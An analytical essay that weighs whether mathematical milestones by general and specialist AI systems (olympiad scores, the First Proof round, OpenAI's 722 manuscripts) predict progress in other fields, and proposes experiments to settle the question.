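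This experiment poses a problem for the criterion of no aimed training. The RL version doesn't meet the criterion, because all of its extra training was in mathematics, yet it scored higher than the original model on all 12 benchmarks. A reader who dismissed its AIME score as a result of targeted training would have missed its improvement in programming.

The criterion of shared weights has the opposite problem. Each imitating copy is a single set of weights descended from a broad model, but it has become much worse at following instructions, which its AIME score does not show. Testing breadth again after training would reveal the loss, but testing it beforehand would not have predicted it, since all the copies started from the same network. None of the five criteria covers whether a model learned by imitation or by RL, which made the biggest difference here. NVIDIA's programming-contest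 models learned mostly by imitation, so it would be sensible to test their other skills before treating them as generalists.

### Specialists and generalists at three olympiads

The IMO offers a dated record of both classes in one contest, though its scores differ in how well anyone checked them.

| Year | System | Class | Points | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | specialist | 28 | two independent judges |
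| 2025 | Google's Gemini | general | 35 | the IMO |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | general | 35 | former medalists hired by OpenAI |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | general | 42 | the IMO, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | not clear | 42 | announced by Huawei |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI | general | 42 | Deedy Das, informally |
| 2026 | Axiom Math's system | presumably specialist | 42 | Deedy Das, informally |

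RedNote told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no large language model had previously earned a perfect score through the official judging process. According to Chen, RedNote's model was still in beta and the lightest in a family of three. Das, by contrast, announced his four perfect scores on LinkedIn. The tie between specialists and generalists at 42 depends on his test and on the assumption, suggested by the company's name, that Axiom Math's system is a specialist.

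General models overtook the specialists' 28 points within 12 months. Models that outsiders could use took longer. The best of them averaged 13 points on the 2025 problems and, if Das is right, several reached 42 on the 2026 ones, so they passed 28 between 12 and 24 months after AlphaProof. If one counts the public Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffold, the lag was about 12 months. Usable models reached full marks at most 12 months after unreleased models reached gold. These dates can't be more precise because the contest is held once a year.

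These lags come from a single case, in one contest, of general models taking over from specialists. That is too little evidence for a rule that general models follow specialists by a year or two. In chess, the specialist Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and for about two decades no general language model existed that could have followed it.

The entries also reflect what companies chose to build. Google DeepMind switched from a prover to Gemini in 2025, but other developers kept working on provers. Seed-Prover and Aristotle each solved five of that year's problems. The two classes tied at five problems in 2025 and apparently at six in 2026. The second tie is weak evidence about their relative strength because solving all six problems earns the maximum score of 42 points.

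Even if one class clearly led, that would show only that it is better at olympiad mathematics. AI has been improving in many fields at once, so gains elsewhere would probably have followed a milestone by either class. General models improved after AlphaProof's silver-level score, but that doesn't show that the score predicted their improvement.

### First Proof

Research mathematics avoids the ceiling because there is always a harder problem, and generalist and specialist systems can attempt the same problems. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on the kind of problems professionals care about. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes its second round, which had ten problems from a wide range of subjects.

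The organizers paid experts to grade the answers, and the graders spent two days together at Harvard. They accepted a proof if a journal would ask for only minor revisions. Some answers were borderline, so the published scores are ranges.

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. IMProofBench, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven using the same ChatGPT model at its core. When that model gets stuck, it can call on a "council" of other models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The scaffold therefore seems to have added about two solved problems. All the entrants together also solved six or seven different problems, so the others probably solved none that IMProofBench missed.

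However, the round doesn't compare the classes. It accepted only publicly available systems, and apart from OpenAI, only three academic groups agreed to its rules. Harmonic, which lets outsiders use its prover Aristotle, didn't enter. A future round could include a Lean prover and a plain chatbot, with the same graders marking both.

The requirement to use public models matters a good deal. In a pilot round in February 2026, companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models, according to Howlett. One of those companies, OpenAI, says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten problems. Such a result may be sound, but outsiders can't try the same model on other tasks, such as checking a contract.

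### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The same difficulty affects a much larger set of results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one family for every 11 problems. However, a family needn't correspond to a single problem, and OpenAI left out results it considered less significant.

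According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the results are mostly due to the model rather than the scaffold. But the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

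The mathematics also needs checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

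OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of training to August 28, 2026. Eleven days later, the company published the same model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof as settling whether smooth fluid motion can break down, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. To get this far in 11 days, the model presumably started from an earlier model's weights, so its training goes back further than August.

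Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company was training the system for "general purpose intelligence", according to The Deep View. That describes an aim but doesn't establish what the model was trained on. OpenAI also says the speed of progress surprised its own mathematicians, which suggests that nobody had planned for results on this scale.

The details accompanying the 722 manuscripts cover computing costs, the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. They don't include the prompts, the training data or the model's performance on anything except mathematics. The model may well be a generalist by the criteria of shared weights and breadth, but the manuscripts don't show that it is.

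GPT-6 Astra is a better case because customers can use it. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), OpenAI credits it with new results on open problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. OpenAI also sells it for preparing spreadsheets and presentations. If both claims hold, it is a generalist by the breadth criterion. But OpenAI attributes its skill at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". If training in mathematics were enough to make it good at spreadsheets, OpenAI would have had less reason to train it for them separately. Astra's mathematical and office skills may have improved together because OpenAI worked on both.

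### Are mathematics and code special?

Even a true generalist's mathematical milestones may be weak evidence of progress in other fields. Developers can run millions of reinforcement learning attempts in mathematics and code because computers can score so much of that work, but no program reliably marks a legal strategy right or wrong.

An October 2026 article in Mint contrasts mathematics with "messier domains". It recalls that five years earlier, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of basic mathematics problems, while children between nine and twelve scored 60%. In 2026, an OpenAI model was producing claimed solutions to famous open problems. A skeptic would attribute the speed of this improvement to the fact that answers in mathematics can be checked. AlphaProof benefited from checkable answers too, so on this view the field in which a system reaches a milestone predicts more than the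 system's class does.

Soon after OpenAI's gold medal in 2025, Gary Marcus asked the company how well the result would transfer to other sciences, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

In a podcast summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's Sebastian Bubeck says that the company's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow. He also argues that because one mistake can ruin a long proof, a model that writes such proofs must learn to find and correct its own errors, a skill other fields need too. He compares this with teaching mathematics to students who will never write proofs in their jobs but will need to think logically.

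The two parts of his answer need different evidence. A general training method still needs a way to score attempts, so it may be slow to help in fields that lack one. If models really learn to correct their own errors, though, practice in mathematics should help even in those fields. The experiment by Huan and colleagues offers some support for this, since practice in mathematics improved programming and science scores. But all 12 of their benchmarks measure accuracy against known answers, so the experiment can't show whether the practice helps where there are none.

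OpenAI can point to a barrier that AI has already overcome. In June 2025, Terence Tao doubted that AI could solve IMO problems in real time, and said of long proofs that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". A month later, OpenAI's model wrote five acceptable proofs, which Noam Brown credited to new techniques for hard-to-verify tasks. A skeptic can reply that a proof is either valid or not, even if checking it takes a long time, whereas two good lawyers may never agree on the best way to run a case.

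Some research proofs are much harder to check than a numerical answer, so success on them would be somewhat better evidence for Bubeck's side. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't match its Lean version. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI has also claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147 pages private until it is convinced they are correct.

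Sometimes people do the checking themselves. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who now works at OpenAI, says he used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old optimization problem in 12 hours, after spending more than 40 hours on it without AI. He caught the model's errors and steered it towards promising ideas. The case shows that a general model can be very useful to an expert, but also that much can depend on having someone who recognizes its mistakes.

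OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said in July 2025 that the RL system behind the olympiad result had also helped train ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for almost ten hours. The Decoder reported that the agent ran on an earlier version with an older base model. The three results appeared in the same week, so none of them predicted the others. They show that OpenAI could use one training system for several tasks, as Google DeepMind had done with AlphaZero's method, but not whether training on mathematics improved the agent.

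### Evidence that would separate the two views

One direct test would be to repeat the experiment by Huan and colleagues with tasks that have no answer key. Researchers would train a model by RL on mathematics alone, then ask lawyers or biologists to compare its memos and research plans with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which. Bubeck's view implies that the trained model should win clearly more than half of the comparisons. If the skeptics are right, it should do little better than the original, even if its scores on science and programming tests rise.

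The experiment would need a larger model than Qwen3-14B, preferably one that already answers in the required form, so that better formatting isn't mistaken for better reasoning. It should also include a copy of the model trained by RL on another subject with checkable answers. If that copy improved just as much, the improvement would be due to RL in general rather than to mathematics.

Companies could run a cheaper version by taking checkpoints they already have, from before and after a period of heavy mathematical training, and testing both on tasks not covered in that training. They would have to publish everything the model was trained on between the two checkpoints, because an improvement in biology can't be attributed to mathematical training if the model was also trained on biology.

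To test whether a system's class predicts progress on other tasks, forecasters would need many milestones from both generalists and specialists. They could write down beforehand which tasks should improve and by how much, then compare the results with the usual rate of progress on those tasks. For the class to be predictive, progress would have to exceed that rate more often after generalists' milestones than after specialists'.

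OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the 722 manuscripts. Outsiders could then give it and Astra the same contracts to check and the same experiments to plan. If the new model is far ahead of Astra in mathematics but about level with it on the contracts and experiments, the skeptics will have a strong case. A clear lead on those tasks too would favor Bubeck, provided OpenAI also discloses how much of the new model's training was in law and biology.
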